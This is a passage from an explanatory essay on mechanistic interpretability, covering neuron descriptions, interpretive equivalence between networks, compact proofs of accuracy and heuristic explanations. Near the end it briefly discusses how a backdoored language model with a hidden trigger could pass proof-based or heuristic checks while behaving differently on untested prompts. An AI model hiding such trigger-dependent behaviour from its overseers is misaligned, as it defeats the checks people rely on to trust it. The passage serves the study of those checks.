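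Palumbo and colleagues described the 34 neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, each neuron has a list of assignments and fires if any of them satisfies the formula. The more detailed description uses decision trees, where an assignment can also make a neuron less likely to fire.

| Test | Error with simple lists | Error with decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Do all 34 neurons match the description? | 30.9% | 18.2% |
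| Does the model's answer change when the description replaces the neurons? | 0.29% | 1.28% |

These are upper confidence limits. The simple lists preserve the output better but describe the neurons less accurately, so someone who checked only outputs would prefer the worse account of the mechanism.

The low output errors also depended on exaggerating the neurons' activations. The researchers counted a neuron as on when its activation was above 0.5, but set it to 2 when they put the description back into the network. Without this boost, the errors rose to 13.5% for the lists and 24.9% for the trees. Both descriptions therefore omit some information about how strongly the neurons fire.

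Whether a network matches a proposed program also depends on how a match is defined. In a second network, which adds numbers modulo 113, the internal values after one step never matched the program's when rounded to one decimal place, but always matched when the test ignored differences that had no effect on later steps. Ignoring such differences is reasonable, but it weakens the test of the internal mechanism.

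### Comparing networks without an explanation

Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without first identifying that algorithm. They call this problem interpretive equivalence. Two explanations count as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their practical test creates variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It then measures how close two networks are by how well a linear transformation can turn one's hidden activations into the other's. If networks A and B use the same algorithm, a variant of A should be no closer to A than B is, on average. If they use different algorithms, the variant should nearly always be closer. The score runs from 0, when the variant is always closer, to 1, when it is closer half the time.

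Sun and Toneva tested this on the task of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on looking for duplicates, and made 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and only 0.01 between the two groups, so the score also reflects broader similarities.

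The next experiment used the indirect-object task, for which earlier work had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit and Pythia models share another. The average similarity scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results are reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply their findings to a larger one. However, models in the same family share more than an algorithm, and their other common features could account for some of the similarity. The experiment on lists is better evidence, because those transformers varied widely in size and architecture.

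Any definition of this kind has to fix the level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that otherwise any two networks with the same outputs count as equivalent. In part of the proof, they build a network that runs both originals side by side and averages their outputs. For XOR, this network would have four hidden units and contain both the counting and inhibiting versions, so each version would be a valid simplification of it.

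### Short proofs as evidence of understanding

Understanding a circuit's structure can make a proof much shorter, as it did for the two parity chains in hardware. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues used proof length to measure understanding. Among proofs that guarantee the same accuracy for a network, a shorter one indicates more understanding.

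Gross explains the idea in the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but this is the longest proof. The claim that its accuracy is at least 0% needs no proof. Running a perfectly accurate network on half of the inputs proves that it is at least 50% accurate. None of this requires understanding the network, so an explanation is informative only if it gives a better bound for the same amount of work.

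The researchers studied transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of several numbers. Trying every input took about a minute with four numbers. Gross estimates that doing the same with 20 numbers would take about as much computation as training GPT-4.

To find a shorter proof, Gross first limits the number of cases it can check. With a vocabulary of 100 numbers, there are 100 million sequences of four. Grouping them by the last number, the largest number and the second largest leaves at most a million groups. If the head attends more to larger numbers, the largest number gets the least attention when the remaining numbers are as large as the group allows. Checking that case gives a lower limit on that attention for the whole group.

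The proof has two parts. A program calculates a bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument shows that this bound is valid for any weights. The length of a proof means the time needed to check it, excluding the time researchers spend studying the network.

The shorter proofs gave looser bounds, but proofs that used more of the network's structure achieved a better trade-off between length and tightness. Gross also found that the nonlinear parts of networks seem hardest to compress, which suggests that interpretability researchers should concentrate on them.

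A short proof is better evidence about a mechanism than a passed equivalence check, because it has to use regularities in the weights. It may still leave out details that don't affect the bound. Short proofs aren't useful for tiny networks. An XOR network has only four possible inputs, so trying them all is already a very short proof.

### The problem of noise

Large networks contain many small effects that have little to do with the behaviour under study. Suppose 1,000 components each raise or lower an answer's score by 0.01. If the signs are independent and random, the total is typically about 0.3 in either direction. A proof based only on the size of each effect has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives a total of 10. If the correct answer leads by 1, these effects will rarely change the result, but the proof can't rule out that they do.

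Superposition causes a similar problem. Proving that a particular set of random directions is nearly perpendicular means checking the pairs, and 10,000 directions form about 50 million pairs.

Gross suggests training networks further to suppress noise that has no function. Some noise comes from circuits that are useful for other tasks, so it can't simply be removed. In that case, it might help to replace random arrangements of directions with systematic ones whose overlaps are easier to bound. He says he has not found a fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger networks. But both methods change the network, so the result might be easier to prove things about without explaining the original.

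The Alignment Research Center supported the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks, because a proof must rule out every harmful interaction, including accidental ones. For example, researchers have found neurons that detect curves and excite later curve detectors. To prove what a later detector does, they would also have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal.

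### Counting what remains surprising

The centre instead uses heuristic explanations, which leave out such interactions until someone finds one. It applied them to the network that finds the largest number, estimating the effect of noise instead of assuming the worst case. The estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

The centre compares heuristic explanations by adding the number of bits needed to state each one to the number of bits of surprise that remain in the behaviour once we know it. Its example is a circuit with eight inputs that always outputs 1. An OR gate joins the circuit's two halves, and one half is the exact negation of the other.

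| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could be 0 or 1, so the total surprise is 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs outputs 1 three-quarters of the time, so noticing that gate reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits per output. The pattern of NOT gates saves almost no bits by itself, but the full pattern proves that the output is always 1.

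By this method, a lookup table is a much worse explanation here than the 23-bit one, because listing the outputs would take 256 bits. But if a network has memorised unrelated facts, there may be no description shorter than a table, and the centre would then accept the table as good enough.

The totals depend on what one considers surprising. Counting one bit for the final OR gate, for example, assumes that AND and OR were equally likely. More seriously, heuristic explanations can miss deliberately hidden behaviour, such as a secret trigger. The centre hopes to address this by developing the explanation during training, so that it reflects how the network acquired its weights. When it described the approach, it was still designing algorithms to do this. For now, heuristic explanations seem more promising for understanding typical behaviour than for ruling out rare failures.

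### When equivalence is enough

Someone who only needs to control a network's outputs may not need to know its mechanism. Suppose a device contains one of the XOR networks, and another component always rounds the inputs to 0 or 1 first. The input ½ never reaches the network, so the two versions are interchangeable. The owner could also replace the network with the four-row table. As in chip design, there is a specification, and the surrounding system guarantees which inputs can occur.

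This argument works well for narrow components with a fixed range of inputs. It also works for properties that people can state without explaining the network. For example, one particular classifier has been proved never to score an image at least 90% for two digits at once. The guarantee covers the original network only until someone changes it, such as by removing a hidden unit, and then the owner would have to check the network again.

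The argument is weaker for a language model that accepts arbitrary text. A model with a hidden trigger could match a harmless program on every prompt a proof covers, such as the 1,280 on Somani's list, and behave differently on others. Scheurer and colleagues write that "an interpretation is only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".
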